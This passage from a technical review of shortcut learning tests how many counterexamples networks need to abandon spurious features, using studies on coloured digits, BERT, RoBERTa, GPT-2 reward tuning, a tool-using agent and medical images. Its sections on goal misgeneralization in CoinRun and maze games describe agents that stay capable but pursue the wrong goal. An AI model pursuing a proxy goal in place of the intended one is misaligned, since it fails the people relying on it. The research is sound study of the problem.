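A simpler rule makes similar predictions. A network trained on N examples might use whichever feature, on its own, would give it the lower test loss after N examples. In the invented example, the digit network already has a lower test loss than the colour network after 400 examples, but its accumulated loss doesn't become lower until 673. Blier and Ollivier call this lag the catch-up phenomenon, and it can be large. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one of their networks was encoding labels in fewer bits than random guessing after 1,000 examples but needed 5,000 to make up for its early losses. Noisier colours, noisier labels and larger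 banks shift both crossings in the same direction, so we can't use the correlation to distinguish the two rules. Plotting the simpler rule's predictions against the same observations might distinguish them, if the lag is large enough.

### Isolated learning as a predictor of competition

The description lengths come from the same network, optimiser and stopping rule as the runs they predict. The experiment supports the claim that how a network learns each feature alone predicts which one wins when both are present. This result is useful and was not guaranteed, but it doesn't test whether λ predicts anything, because nobody measured λ.

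Training details such as the stopping rule can affect both the predicted and the observed crossovers. Marty and colleagues stopped training after three passes through the data without a sufficient improvement. With 64 examples per step, three passes take six steps on 100 images and about 470 on 10,000, so networks trained on more data have more steps in which to escape a plateau. If features that are slow to learn need those extra steps, a larger dataset helps networks learn them for reasons unrelated to compression. The same rule applies to the networks trained on one feature, so it would shift the prediction along with the observation. Repeating the study with a fixed number of steps would show how much the stopping rule matters.

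Training on one feature at a time also leaves out any effect the features have on each other. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that one such effect can help the intended feature, because breaking examples gain influence over the weights once the network has thoroughly learned the shortcut, much as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simplified dynamics. A stronger shortcut might then speed up the switch, whereas the compression account predicts a delay. On the coloured digits, a stronger shortcut delayed the switch, but the net effect could differ in other networks.

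The dependence on dataset size may not hold for other networks either. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared plain networks like this one with transformers on features that depend on whether a hidden subset of input bits has an odd or even sum. The plain networks improved steadily with more data. With a fixed number of training steps, transformers could end up less accurate when trained on a larger dataset, because they learned more slowly from it. Increasing the steps in proportion to the data reduced this effect but did not remove it. A transformer might therefore switch later than predicted from its description lengths, or go back to the simple feature as the dataset grows.

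Marty and colleagues say pretraining should have the opposite effect. A network pretrained on images needs fewer examples to learn a complicated feature, so it should switch from the shortcut to that feature with a smaller dataset.

### A constant penalty and a growing one

In the two-part formula, the description length L of a given predictor is constant, while the complexity penalty in the free energy grows as λ log n. For a Bayesian learner, however, the prequential total equals the free energy, because the product of the probabilities the learner gives to each label in turn is the probability of all the labels together, and the free energy is minus the logarithm of that probability. A free energy of nL + λ log n, where L is now Watanabe's average loss, therefore implies that the excess loss falls roughly as λ/n. The area under this learning curve keeps growing logarithmically with n,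 and Blier and Ollivier give the same growth for regular models.

The envelope largely removes the disagreement. Its value at N is the whole area up to N, so it grows as λ log N when the learning curves have the λ/n form. The constant penalty applies only to a predictor that has finished learning. One could therefore test singular learning theory with these learning curves by checking whether the excess loss falls as 1/n and whether the coefficient matches an independent estimate of λ. For example, an excess loss of 0.01 nats after 2,000 examples would correspond to λ = 20.

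### Count, share and total

In each series the minority share stays fixed while the dataset grows, so the numbers of breaking and ordinary examples rise together. If a network switches at 1,200 images, the cause may be that 300 breaking examples are enough to stop it relying on colour, or that it needs about 1,200 images to learn digit shapes at all. Either could explain the switch in Scenario A, but a threshold based only on the share could not, because the share is 25% throughout.

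Comparing series with different minority shares is more informative. For the next table, we assume that the digit predictor takes 1,000 bits more than the colour predictor and makes no errors, and we ignore half-learned predictors.

| Minority share | Predicted crossover (images) | Breaking examples at the crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7,070 | 141 |
| 5% | 3,490 | 175 |
| 10% | 2,130 | 213 |
| 25% | 1,230 | 308 |

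The predicted total falls almost sixfold while the count of breaking examples only doubles. If learning the digits were the only obstacle, the total would hardly change. Marty and colleagues found earlier switches when colour was less reliable, which favours the compression account, although how steeply the total falls matters more than whether it falls. Adding only ordinary examples to a fixed set of breaking ones, as proposed earlier, would separate the two explanations completely.

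### How robust a network is at the crossover

The envelope jumps from one feature to the other, but the networks changed gradually. Marty and colleagues attribute the gradual change to hybrid solutions that use some of each feature. Their theory leaves these out because each candidate predictor uses only one kind of feature.

In a gradual switch, the observed crossover comes well before the network is reliable. Let A be its accuracy on images where colour agrees with the label and B its accuracy on breaking examples, and assume that both labels are equally common and equally hard. In Scenario A, shuffling the colours lowers accuracy by 0.25(A − B), and shuffling the digits lowers it by 0.5(A + B − 1). The crossover comes when these are equal, which happens when A + 3B = 2, so if A is 95%, B is 35% at the crossover.

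At the observed crossover, the network still misclassifies about two thirds of the breaking examples, which is worse than guessing. The same calculation gives a B below 50% for any minority share under one half, as long as the network does better than chance on the majority. N/4 is the number of breaking examples at which digit shape begins to matter more than colour. Good worst-group accuracy requires more breaking examples, and how many more depends on how gradual the switch from colour to shape is.

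## Controlled experiments that add counterexamples in language and game tasks

In the coloured-digit experiment, the number of counterexamples rose only because the whole dataset grew. Several experiments on text and simple video games keep the dataset the same size and replace a growing share of it with counterexamples, which is a more direct way to find the critical count. Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and use models far smaller than today's.

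### Sequences of numbers

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) trained a small recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, to classify sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut feature was whether the sequence contained a 2. They tried four intended features, from very easy (the sequence contains a 1) to hard (its first and last numbers are the same).

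Each training set started as 200,000 sequences. Half had both features and the label 1, and half had neither and the label 0. The experimenters then replaced 200, 2,000, 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 or 100,000 of them (0.1% to 50%) with counterexamples, which contain a 2 but lack the intended feature and so have the label 0.

They also measured the description length of each feature by prequential coding, which allows a rough check of the formula for the critical count. At 99% confidence, each breaking example offsets 6.6 bits (4.6 nats), so the predicted count is the gap in description length, in bits, divided by 6.6. The shortcut's description length is about 400 bits in every case.

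| Intended feature | Description length (bits) | Predicted critical count | Share of the 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a 1 | 290 | 0 | 0% |
| Starts with the same number twice | 175,740 | 26,000 | 13% |
| Has the same number twice in a row | 242,200 | 36,000 | 18% |
| First number equals last | 397,640 | 60,000 | 30% |

The predicted counts rank the intended features in the right order. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, the network made no errors with 200 breaking examples, the smallest number tested above zero. It still failed with a large share of breaking examples when the first number had to equal the last. Lovering and colleagues describe a fairly clear relation between description length and error at every share they tried. The predicted counts are harder to check than their order, partly because two of them fall between the same neighbouring test points, 20,000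 and 40,000.

A bigger problem is that the description lengths are inflated. Without a network, 200,000 yes-or-no labels can be sent in 200,000 bits, yet two of the lengths in the table are higher. Lovering and colleagues explain that the networks trained on the small early blocks overfit, then predict the next block confidently but badly. A network that is 99% confident and wrong half the time uses 3.3 bits per label. When they measured the hardest feature on a different set of sequences, they got 607,000 bits instead of 398,000, which would raise the predicted count from 60,000 to 92,000.

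The figure of 6.6 bits is also too high when breaking examples are this common. With 60,000 of them, 46% of the sequences that contain a 2 have the label 0, and a shortcut that adjusts its confidence to match loses only about 2.2 bits per breaking example. Its total loss never exceeds about 139,000 bits at any share of breaking examples, which is less than each of the three large gaps. Taken literally, these description lengths imply that this shortcut would beat all three harder features however many breaking examples there were. Lovering and colleagues report that errors fall once breaking examples are very common, which suggests that the true lengths are lower. This evidence is weak too, because once breaking examples make up more than a third of the data, most sequences with a 2 have the label 0, and a network can get the breaking ones right by answering 0 whenever it finds a 2.

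The design also tests the shortcut in only one direction, because no training sequence has the intended feature without a 2. A network can therefore fit all the training data by requiring both features. Such a network classifies the breaking examples correctly but fails on the other minority group, sequences with only the intended feature. Lovering and colleagues saw networks do well on sequences with both features and badly on those with only the intended one. Worst-group accuracy can therefore stay low even when networks classify the breaking examples correctly.

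### Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences

The same paper repeats the experiment with English sentences and language models pretrained on large amounts of text, including BERT and T5. The models must tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one version, the intended feature is whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut is whether the sentence begins with a word such as "often", so an ungrammatical sentence that begins with "often" is a breaking example.

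Lovering and colleagues built 20 such pairs of features, each with 2,000 training sentences. The shares of breaking sentences were the same as before, giving counts of 2, 20, 100, 200, 400 or 1,000. For each pair they recorded the lowest share at which the model's F-score exceeded 0.99. The F-score combines the fraction of grammatical sentences that the model labels grammatical with the fraction of its "grammatical" labels that are correct. The test set had 1,000 sentences of each kind, so a model that scores above 0.99 can misclassify at most about 20 of the 1,000 breaking sentences. This standard is much stricter than the crossover in the coloured-digit experiment, where the network could still misclassify most breaking examples.

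They then ranked the 20 pairs by the number of breaking examples needed and by relative extractability, which is the shortcut's description length divided by the intended feature's. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, so models needed fewer breaking examples when the intended feature was relatively easy. When the intended feature was easier than the shortcut, models learned it without any breaking examples, as the formula predicts for a negative complexity gap.

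The formula depends on the difference between the two description lengths, not their ratio. The correlations were slightly stronger with the difference, at −0.84 for BERT and −0.74 for T5, but with 20 pairs the improvement is too small to show which measure is better. Which model has the stronger correlation also depends on the method. When Lovering and colleagues replaced description length with a closely related measure, the area under the validation loss curve, the correlations with the ratio were −0.64 for BERT and −0.81 for T5.

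As with the coloured digits, the correlation doesn't show whether the predicted counts are the right size. BERT's largest gap was about 415 bits, for a task in which sentence length is the shortcut. At 6.6 bits per breaking example, that gives a predicted count of 63, so all of BERT's predicted counts lie between 0 and 63. The experiment tested counts of 0, 2, 20 and 100, which are too far apart to check each prediction.

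Lovering and colleagues also point out that they haven't shown a causal link. The 20 pairs differ in their grammar and shortcuts, and nobody changed the description length of a feature while holding the rest of the task constant.

### Ten, thirty or a hundred counterexamples

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, came closer to changing only the complexity gap. They ran the same tasks with 13 versions of the model RoBERTa that had been pretrained, or trained beforehand, on different amounts of text. More pretraining should make grammatical features easier to use and so reduce the gap. But it also changes the network's starting weights, so the test doesn't completely isolate the effect of the gap.

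The researchers combined four grammatical features with five superficial ones to make 20 tasks. In one task, every sentence labeled 1 has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the". Each training set had 10,000 sentences, and the researchers replaced 10, 30 or 100 of them (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%) with counterexamples, in which the two features disagree and the label follows the grammar. These counterexamples contradict the shortcut for both labels, unlike those in the number sequences.

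The score runs from −1, when a model always follows the superficial feature, to +1, when it always follows the grammatical one. The test sentences used different templates and, where the task depended on particular words, different words, so memorizing the counterexamples would not have raised the score. The table shows where the grammatical rule began to overtake the superficial one across the 20 tasks. The last column inverts the formula for the critical count. With 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, each counterexample offsets half a unit of Δλ.

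| Words of pretraining | Breaking examples at the switch | Implied complexity gap Δλ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Switch incomplete at 100 | Above 50 |
| 10 million or 100 million | 30 to 100 | 15 to 50 |
| 1 billion | 10 to 30 | 5 to 15 |
| About 30 billion | Partway through the switch at 0 | Near 0 |

These values of Δλ are plausible, but they are only the measured counts converted to other units, because nobody estimated λ for these models. The direction of the change is still good evidence that the critical count rises with the gap. In separate tests, most of the models could learn each feature when it was the only one available, so the models with less pretraining had not simply failed to represent the grammar.

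The number of breaking examples needed also depended on the features. Most models relied on grammar over sentence length even with no breaking examples, but they relied strongly on whether a sentence was in title case. When title case competed with the presence of an irregular past-tense verb, the model pretrained on 30 billion words needed 10 breaking examples, and the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. A single critical count for RoBERTa would therefore be of little use.

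In the same task, the models with 1 million words eventually gave up the shortcut without adopting the grammatical rule. The formula doesn't cover this outcome because it compares only two solutions. The outcome would look like success in an experiment that recorded only whether the network had stopped following the shortcut.

### Coins that move

Reinforcement learning has its own version of shortcut learning, called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a platform game where the agent starts on the left and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and pits. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end.

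They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Changing only 2% of the levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, and changing more levels increased this further. These agents normally trained on 100,000 levels, so 2% is about 2,000.

But not all of those 2,000 levels contradict the shortcut, because an agent that runs right will often hit a moved coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right collected a randomly placed coin in 55.5% of levels, and an agent trained without moved coins did so in 59.1%. By that estimate, roughly 900 of the 2,000 levels would have penalised an agent for ignoring the coin. The number of counterexamples needed to break the shortcut may be far lower still, because 2% was the smallest share above zero that Langosco and colleagues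 tried.

A second experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that the effect of counterexamples depends on how much reward the agent loses on each one, as well as on their number. They trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, placing the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner. If the region has four squares, the cheese is off the corner in about three quarters of the levels. Yet the agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. A likely reason is that an agent at the corner is already close to the cheese, so it loses little reward by taking the shortcut. In the formula, m is very large and δ is small.

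A similar change in CoinRun gave a different result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper with nearly the same title, varied the part of the level where coins could appear, using ten random seeds for each setting. Training with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins everywhere else. The possible positions were 80%, 90% and 100% of the way along, so about two thirds of the training levels had a coin away from the end. An agent that misses the coin in this game gets no reward, which may be why small displacements had more effect than they did in the maze.

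### A newer test with rarer counterexamples

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) added measurements below 2%. They built three maze games and varied the share of breaking levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Ordinary training drew new levels throughout instead of using a fixed dataset, so the thresholds below are shares, with the count each implies per 100,000 levels.

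| Game | Shortcut | Share needed | Per 100,000 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the top left corner | About 10% | 10,000 |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys, even useless ones | About 10% | 10,000 |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% | 1,000 |

The difference between the two cheese games fits the idea that a larger complexity gap requires more counterexamples. Finding the corner is probably simpler than finding the cheese, because the corner is always in the same place. The agent has to look for the dish much as it looks for the cheese, so finding the dish is probably no simpler. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not measure complexity, and the games differ in other ways.

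Their results for longer training are harder to reconcile with the formula. If a nearly fixed number of breaking levels were enough, an agent trained on ten times as many levels would succeed with about a tenth of the share of breaking levels. In the game with the dish, training for substantially longer made the agent only slightly more robust, which suggests that the threshold is closer to a fixed share of breaking levels than to a fixed number.

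They also prove a theorem suggesting that the share of levels that break the shortcut matters, rather than their number. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that 1% of levels break the shortcut. An agent that ignores the cheese then loses at most 0.01 in average reward, so training that stops anywhere within 0.01 of the best possible average could end with this agent, no matter how many levels it has used. The theorem doesn't predict which agent training will find. But the critical count assumes that a tiny average loss becomes decisive with enough data, and this needn't hold for a training procedure that stops improving at some average level of performance.

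How often training uses each breaking level matters too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that find levels where the agent falls far short of the best possible reward and train on them more often. In the corner game, all of these methods worked when 1% of the original levels were breaking. The strongest method worked in all three games at every nonzero share of breaking levels, down to 1 in 100,000, though it needed an exact calculation of the best possible reward. So very few breaking levels in the source can be enough if training uses them often.

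### Language models trained with rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated Lovering and colleagues' experiment with rewards instead of labels. They trained the 2019 language model GPT-2 to continue film reviews. They gave high rewards to positive continuations when the prompt had the intended feature and to negative continuations when it did not.

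The training set had 24,576 prompts, so shares of it convert directly into counts. The table covers the three tasks in which the intended feature had the greater description length. The predicted count is again the gap in description length divided by 6.6 bits.

| Intended feature | Shortcut feature | Gap (bits) | Predicted count | Count needed for high reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Prompt begins with "A" | 61 | 9 | 246 (1%) |
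| A high rating out of ten | The word "review" after the rating | 90 | 14 | 1,229 (5%) |
| An even number of spaces | Prompt begins with a dash | 736 | 111 | 12,288 (50%) |

The predicted order again matches the measured order, and tasks whose intended feature was easier than the shortcut needed no counterexamples. But the measured counts are 27 to 111 times the predicted ones. From the first row to the last, the gap increases twelvefold while the measured count increases fiftyfold.

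Some of this mismatch is expected. Rewards aren't log losses, so a breaking prompt needn't be worth 6.6 bits. But a different value per prompt would scale all three predictions equally, so the disproportion would remain. The last row is unreliable. Cruz and colleagues designed its intended feature to be practically impossible to extract, and the feature's description length of about 900 bits may mostly reflect the number of labels used to measure it. At a share of 50%, the model also got much lower rewards on prompts with both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to always write negative text, which earns a high reward on every breaking prompt even if the model doesn't count spaces. Without that row, the comparison rests on two tasks with similar gaps.

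Results from a small transformer trained with rewards on sequences of digits are a clearer sign that rewards raise the number of counterexamples needed. For the easiest feature, the presence of a 1, the intended feature and the shortcut had almost the same description length (213 and 214 bits), so the formula predicts that almost no counterexamples are needed. Cruz and colleagues report that the reward exceeded 0.9 when 10% of the prompts were counterexamples, whereas the recurrent network trained on labels made no errors at 0.1%. The networks and their data differ, so rewards may not explain all of the hundredfold difference, though Cruz and colleagues say that reinforcement learning has more trouble finding the best policy at all.

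A more recent experiment on language agents, *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), suggests another influence on the count. It trained an agent that could search the web or run code on a mixture of factual questions and maths problems. In one version, some factual questions carried a tag associated with searching. The agent then searched much more often on maths problems with the same tag, where searching is useless. In the reverse version, the maths problems carried a tag associated with code, and the agent ran code on tagged factual questions about as often as before. The groups were equally unbalanced in both versions.

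The share of counterexamples therefore can't explain the difference. A difference in complexity might, but the paper points to training progress, since the agent kept improving on factual questions but improved little on maths. A shortcut may depend on the network still learning the task, which the formula for m* doesn't take into account.

### How abrupt the switch is

With a clean intended feature and only two competing solutions, the posterior should switch within two or three counterexamples. None of these experiments tested counts close enough together to show a switch that sharp. Warstadt and colleagues call the change in their models a phase transition, but a change somewhere between 10 and 30 examples could be a sudden jump at, say, 17 or a steady climb across the range.

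Averaging over tasks makes it harder to judge how abruptly a model switches. BERT's predicted counts for its 20 pairs of features range from 0 to 63, so its average accuracy would rise gradually over that range even if it switched abruptly at the predicted count on every pair. The combined scores of Warstadt and colleagues have the same limitation, since their 20 tasks clearly have different thresholds.

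*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) is one of the few experiments of this kind on larger and more recent models. It covers two models that answer questions about images, with 11 billion and 7 billion parameters. The researchers collected images with misleading cues and varied their share of the fine-tuning data from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. They then tested the models on kinds of cue that were absent from the fine-tuning data. As the share rose, accuracy on these images rose and accuracy on ordinary images fell. This shows that counterexamples to some shortcuts can help with others, an effect that a formula for one shortcut at a time leaves out. But steps of 20 points can easily miss a critical count in the tens or hundreds, and a mixture of many shortcuts would blur any sharp switch.

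*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) gives the clearest report of a sharp change, although its added examples don't contradict the shortcut. It trained small language models to turn statements into questions. For "the dog that can swim will bark", the correct rule moves "will" to the front, while the shortcut, a simpler rule, moves the first auxiliary verb, "can". The training data had 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements that the model only had to copy. The researchers varied how many of the copied statements had a clause in the middle, like "that can swim".

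The model could still learn a rule for forming questions when 500 of the copied statements (1%) had such a clause. Without any, it learned neither rule, and its accuracy on the test questions fell to about 25%, no better than guessing. Copying a sentence is equally easy under both rules, so those 500 statements added nothing to the loss gap. They must have changed which rule was easier to learn, much as the extra bracket strings did in *Patterning*. A sharp change in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that accumulated loss has overtaken a complexity penalty.

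In the same experiment, with a more even mixture of copied statements, the rules competed, and accuracy on the test questions kept rising and falling during training in more of the runs than when nearly all the statements favoured one rule. Near a threshold, the measured result can therefore depend on the random seed and on when the experimenter stops training. Lovering and colleagues used three seeds per setting, which is too few to distinguish a gradual change within each network from a gradual change in how many networks have switched.

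## Worst-group accuracy on image and tabular datasets as group sizes change

Nobody knows exactly which features a model could use in photographs, medical images or census records, or how complex those features are. These datasets can still test two predictions of the free-energy formula. Worst-group accuracy should jump when the number of minority examples reaches a critical count, and discarding ordinary examples should make little difference, because that count depends on dataset size n only through log n.

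### Error as a power of the group's count

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, divided each of five datasets into two groups, varied how many training examples came from each, and measured the error on each group separately. They model a group's error as

error ≈ a · m^(−p) + b · n^(−q) + floor

where m is the number of training examples from that group, n is the total, and no amount of data removes the floor. They fitted the formula to 1,240 training runs, covering 124 combinations of group sizes with ten random seeds each. The table gives the fitted exponents for both groups.

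| Dataset and task | Groups | Model | Smallest m in the fit | p (own group) | q (total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4: moves by air or on land? | Animals; vehicles | Pretrained image network | 500 | 0.47; 0.54 | No effect |
| ISIC: is the skin lesion malignant? | Aged 55 and over; under 55 | Pretrained image network | 200 | 0.20; 0.13 | No effect; 0.30 |
| Goodreads: star rating of a review | History; fantasy | Logistic regression | 2,500 | 0.07; 0.02 | 0.37; 0.39 |
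| MOOC: did the student earn a certificate? | At most secondary education; more | Random forest | 50 | 0.14; 0.07 | 0.63; 0.61 |
| Adult: income above $50,000? | Women; men | Random forest | 50 | 0.02; 0.21 | 0.59; 0.50 |

An exponent of about 0.5 means a group needs four times as many examples to halve its error. For the animals in CIFAR-4, the fitted error falls smoothly from 20% with 500 images to 14% with 1,000 and 4.9% with 10,000. With an exponent of 0.13, halving the first term takes about 200 times as many examples. With the exponent of 0.02 for fantasy reviews, it would take 10^15 times as many, so in practice the error depends on the total number of reviews and hardly at all on how many are fantasy reviews.

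The fits describe the overall trends, but their parameters are unstable. When Rolf and colleagues removed demographic information from the MOOC model's inputs, the exponent for the less educated group rose from 0.14 to 1.0. They also fitted the formula to ten small pilot samples of Goodreads reviews to choose the mix of genres for a new dataset of 40,000 reviews. The recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82% across the samples.

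The more serious gap for a test of the critical count is at small m. Rolf and colleagues left the smallest groups out of the fit, including every CIFAR-4 group below 500 images. All the critical counts in the worked example, from 8 to 301, lie in that range. The formula can't hold all the way down to zero, because below about 67 images it gives the animals an error above 50%, which is worse than guessing, and below about 15 it gives an error above 100%. The curve must therefore change shape somewhere in the omitted range, and it could contain a step.

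The formula also cannot represent a critical share. On CIFAR-4 the fitted coefficient b is practically zero. This could mean that only the group's own count matters, or that extra examples from the other group do harm, since the fit didn't allow b to be negative.

These groups also aren't minority groups in the sense used so far. Half the animals in CIFAR-4 move by air and half on land, and the same is true of the vehicles, so knowing the group doesn't help predict the label. Training a network on few animals gives it few examples of animals to learn from, but doesn't create a shortcut that the animals would contradict.

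### A limit on every learner

Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, proved that some dependence on the minority count is unavoidable. In their first theorem each input is a single number between 0 and 1, one label is rarer than the other in training, and both are equally common in testing. The distribution of inputs for each label changes only gradually, but the learner knows nothing else about it. Whatever the learning method, there is then a distribution on which its expected error exceeds the best possible by at least

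1 / (600 m^(1/3))

where m is the number of training examples with the rarer label. The number with the common label doesn't appear, so even an infinite supply of them would not remove the limit. A simple method reaches the same rate, apart from the constant: discard common examples until both labels are equally numerous, cut the line into intervals, and predict the majority label in each interval.

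This is a very weak bound on actual accuracy. For the 56 waterbirds on land, it guarantees an excess error of only 0.04%. The bound is interesting because it shrinks slowly, since halving it takes eight times as many minority examples.

A second theorem covers two groups with different inputs but the same rule for assigning labels. If the groups' inputs overlap by 1%, each majority example counts for about 0.5% of a minority example in the bound. The result comes from hard cases where learning the labels in one region gives almost no information about the labels in the other. On Waterbirds, this would mean that seeing a gull on water didn't help in recognising a gull on land. The critical count assumes the opposite, that one solution works on both backgrounds and training only has to select it.

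Chatterji and colleagues started with photographs of 2,500 cats and 500 dogs and gave the dogs extra weight in training. Adding only dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6 points, while adding only cats left it unchanged or lowered it slightly. Adding both in the original ratio raised accuracy by less than 2 points more than adding only dogs. Accuracy in this experiment therefore depended on the number of dogs and hardly at all on their share of the data. However, the rare group was defined by its label, and the data contained no deliberate shortcut.

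### How many steps can make a smooth curve

A smooth curve can still result from abrupt switches, as in the proof of the first theorem. The proof builds its hard cases from K small bumps in the distribution of inputs, each of which can favour either label. A learner can detect which label a bump favours only once it has a number of examples proportional to K³, and getting the bumps wrong raises the error by an amount proportional to 1/K. Taking the worst K for each m gives an error that falls smoothly as m^(−1/3).

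Something similar could happen with the critical count. Suppose the minority group contains many kinds of image, such as different bird species, and the network needs a separate piece of the intended solution for each kind. Suppose also that each piece has a critical count of 40 examples of its own kind, as in the worked example, and that the network gets every image of a kind wrong until it reaches that count. Common kinds then switch before rare ones. If the frequency of the k-th most common kind is proportional to 1/k², the remaining error falls roughly as m^(−1/2).

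| Examples from the group | Kinds past their threshold | Error on the group | Fitted error, CIFAR-4 animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 100% | Outside the fit |
| 100 | 1 | 39% | Outside the fit |
| 500 | 2 | 24% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 17% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 11% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 12 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

The frequencies in this example were a free choice, and others would give different exponents, so the close match with CIFAR-4 is not evidence for the mechanism. The example does show that thresholds can produce a power law, so a power law is not evidence against them. But a theory that allows any distribution of thresholds can fit almost any falling curve, so it predicts little about the curve's shape.

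Averaging over runs could also smooth out a step, but the runs would then differ widely. If each network jumped from guessing to no errors at its own threshold, an average error of 14% at 1,000 images would mean that 28% of the networks were still guessing, and the standard deviation between runs would be more than 20 points. The thresholds would also have to vary more than twentyfold between networks to keep the average falling from 500 images to 10,000. If each network instead had many thresholds, every run would give nearly the same curve. To detect thresholds within a network, an experimenter would have to follow individual test images as the count rises and check whether each one goes from wrong to right at a particular count and stays right.

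### When a group's count makes no difference

The exponents for Goodreads and Adult suggest that some groups hardly need examples of their own. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict which groups do need them. They trained networks on handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, then trained them further on datasets of constant size in which a group's share varied from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points.

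The slope of a group's accuracy against its share of the further training data ranged from 0 to 0.14. The chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not that data included any. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it had seen none from that source. Three common explanations failed to predict which groups would benefit: how rare the group was in the original training data, how badly the model did on it at first, and how unequal its labels were.

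The distance between the two groups in the network's internal representation did predict how much the training mix affected a group's accuracy. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, which its last layer uses to classify the image. Alloula and colleagues compared these lists for images from different groups with the same label, using the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. They prove that if this distance is at most ε and only the last layer changes, two versions of the model trained on different mixes can differ in their accuracy on a group by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracy. If overall accuracy stays the same, a distance of 0.02 therefore limits the change in a group's accuracy to four points.

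The digit task was to tell odd from even, with some digits red and others green, and colour unrelated to the label. The distance between digits under 5 and the rest was 0.17, about twice the distance between colours. Accuracy on the low or the high digits fell sharply when they became rare, but accuracy on red and green digits stayed about the same even when one colour was absent. Across the real datasets, greater distance went with greater sensitivity to the mix, and this also held when Alloula and colleagues trained all the layers. Training one model to keep the groups closer together reduced the distance by about 13% and the slope from 0.01 to 0.00, a tiny effect in the right direction.

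For shortcuts, this result helps most when a network already represents waterbirds in the same way on land and on water. Such a network needs few or no breaking examples, much like the pretrained language models that preferred grammar to sentence length from the start. If the network relies on the background, the distance is probably close to 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing. The distance may also shift as breaking examples make the background less useful. Alloula and colleagues found it roughly constant across mixes, but they attribute this to their groups differing in features that matter for the task, and a shortcut feature is not one of those.

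They also checked for threshold effects by fitting a separate line to shares between 0 and 10%. A straight line can show a steep rise over that range, but it can't distinguish a jump after twenty examples from steady improvement.

### Varying the minority on shortcut datasets

A few recent experiments use deliberate shortcuts. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a patch appears on a growing fraction of the dogs in the training set and on nothing else. Testing on ships with the patch shows whether the network associates the patch with dogs. Accuracy on these ships fell quickly as patches became more common, but the network still recognised dogs without the patch until almost every training dog had one. The training set never contained ships with the patch, but it contained some plain dogs up to the end. This fits a small critical count of plain dogs and a small critical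 share equally well, because changing the fraction of patched dogs changes both.

Studies of medical images have the same ambiguity, because a stronger correlation between the shortcut and the label reduces both the number of counterexamples and their share of the data. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) used CelebA, chest X-rays and brain scans, with gender or sex as the shortcut feature, and found that its measures of shortcut use varied with how strongly the feature was associated with the label in training. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) also reports that reliance on the shortcut depended on the strength of the correlation, and that methods for reducing that reliance improved accuracy when the correlation was strong.

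Delzer and Bender compared versions of their datasets with two rare groups and versions with only one. The networks tended to have higher accuracy, averaged over the groups, when only one group was rare. Part of that difference comes from the averaging. If there are four groups, a network that fails completely on two and gets the others right averages 50%, and one that fails completely on only one averages 75%, even if it relies on the shortcut just as much.

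The effect of a counterexample also depends on its label. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) trained strong models on labels from weaker models, using Waterbirds and three other image datasets. When the weaker model had learned from balanced data, raising the minority share among the images it labelled increased the strong model's gain in worst-group accuracy. When the weaker model had learned the shortcut, that gain shrank as the minority share rose from its original value (5% on Waterbirds) to 50%. This is probably because a model that relies on the background mislabels many waterbirds on land as landbirds, and an image with that label supports the shortcut instead of contradicting it.

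### Keeping the minority and discarding the rest

Sagawa and colleagues' theorem on memorising exceptions implies a critical share. In the accompanying experiments, they came close to separating count from share.

The first simulations used 3,000 examples, each with 100 inputs carrying the intended feature and 100 carrying the shortcut. The intended inputs are so noisy that even the best classifier using them gets 16% of examples wrong, while the shortcut inputs reveal the shortcut feature almost perfectly. All the models were trained with extra weight on the minority. With 10% breaking examples, the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit all the training data, while large models levelled off at around 55%. With 50% breaking examples, large models had a lower worst-group error than any small one. Replacing the shortcut inputs with pure noise also removed the disadvantage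 of large models.

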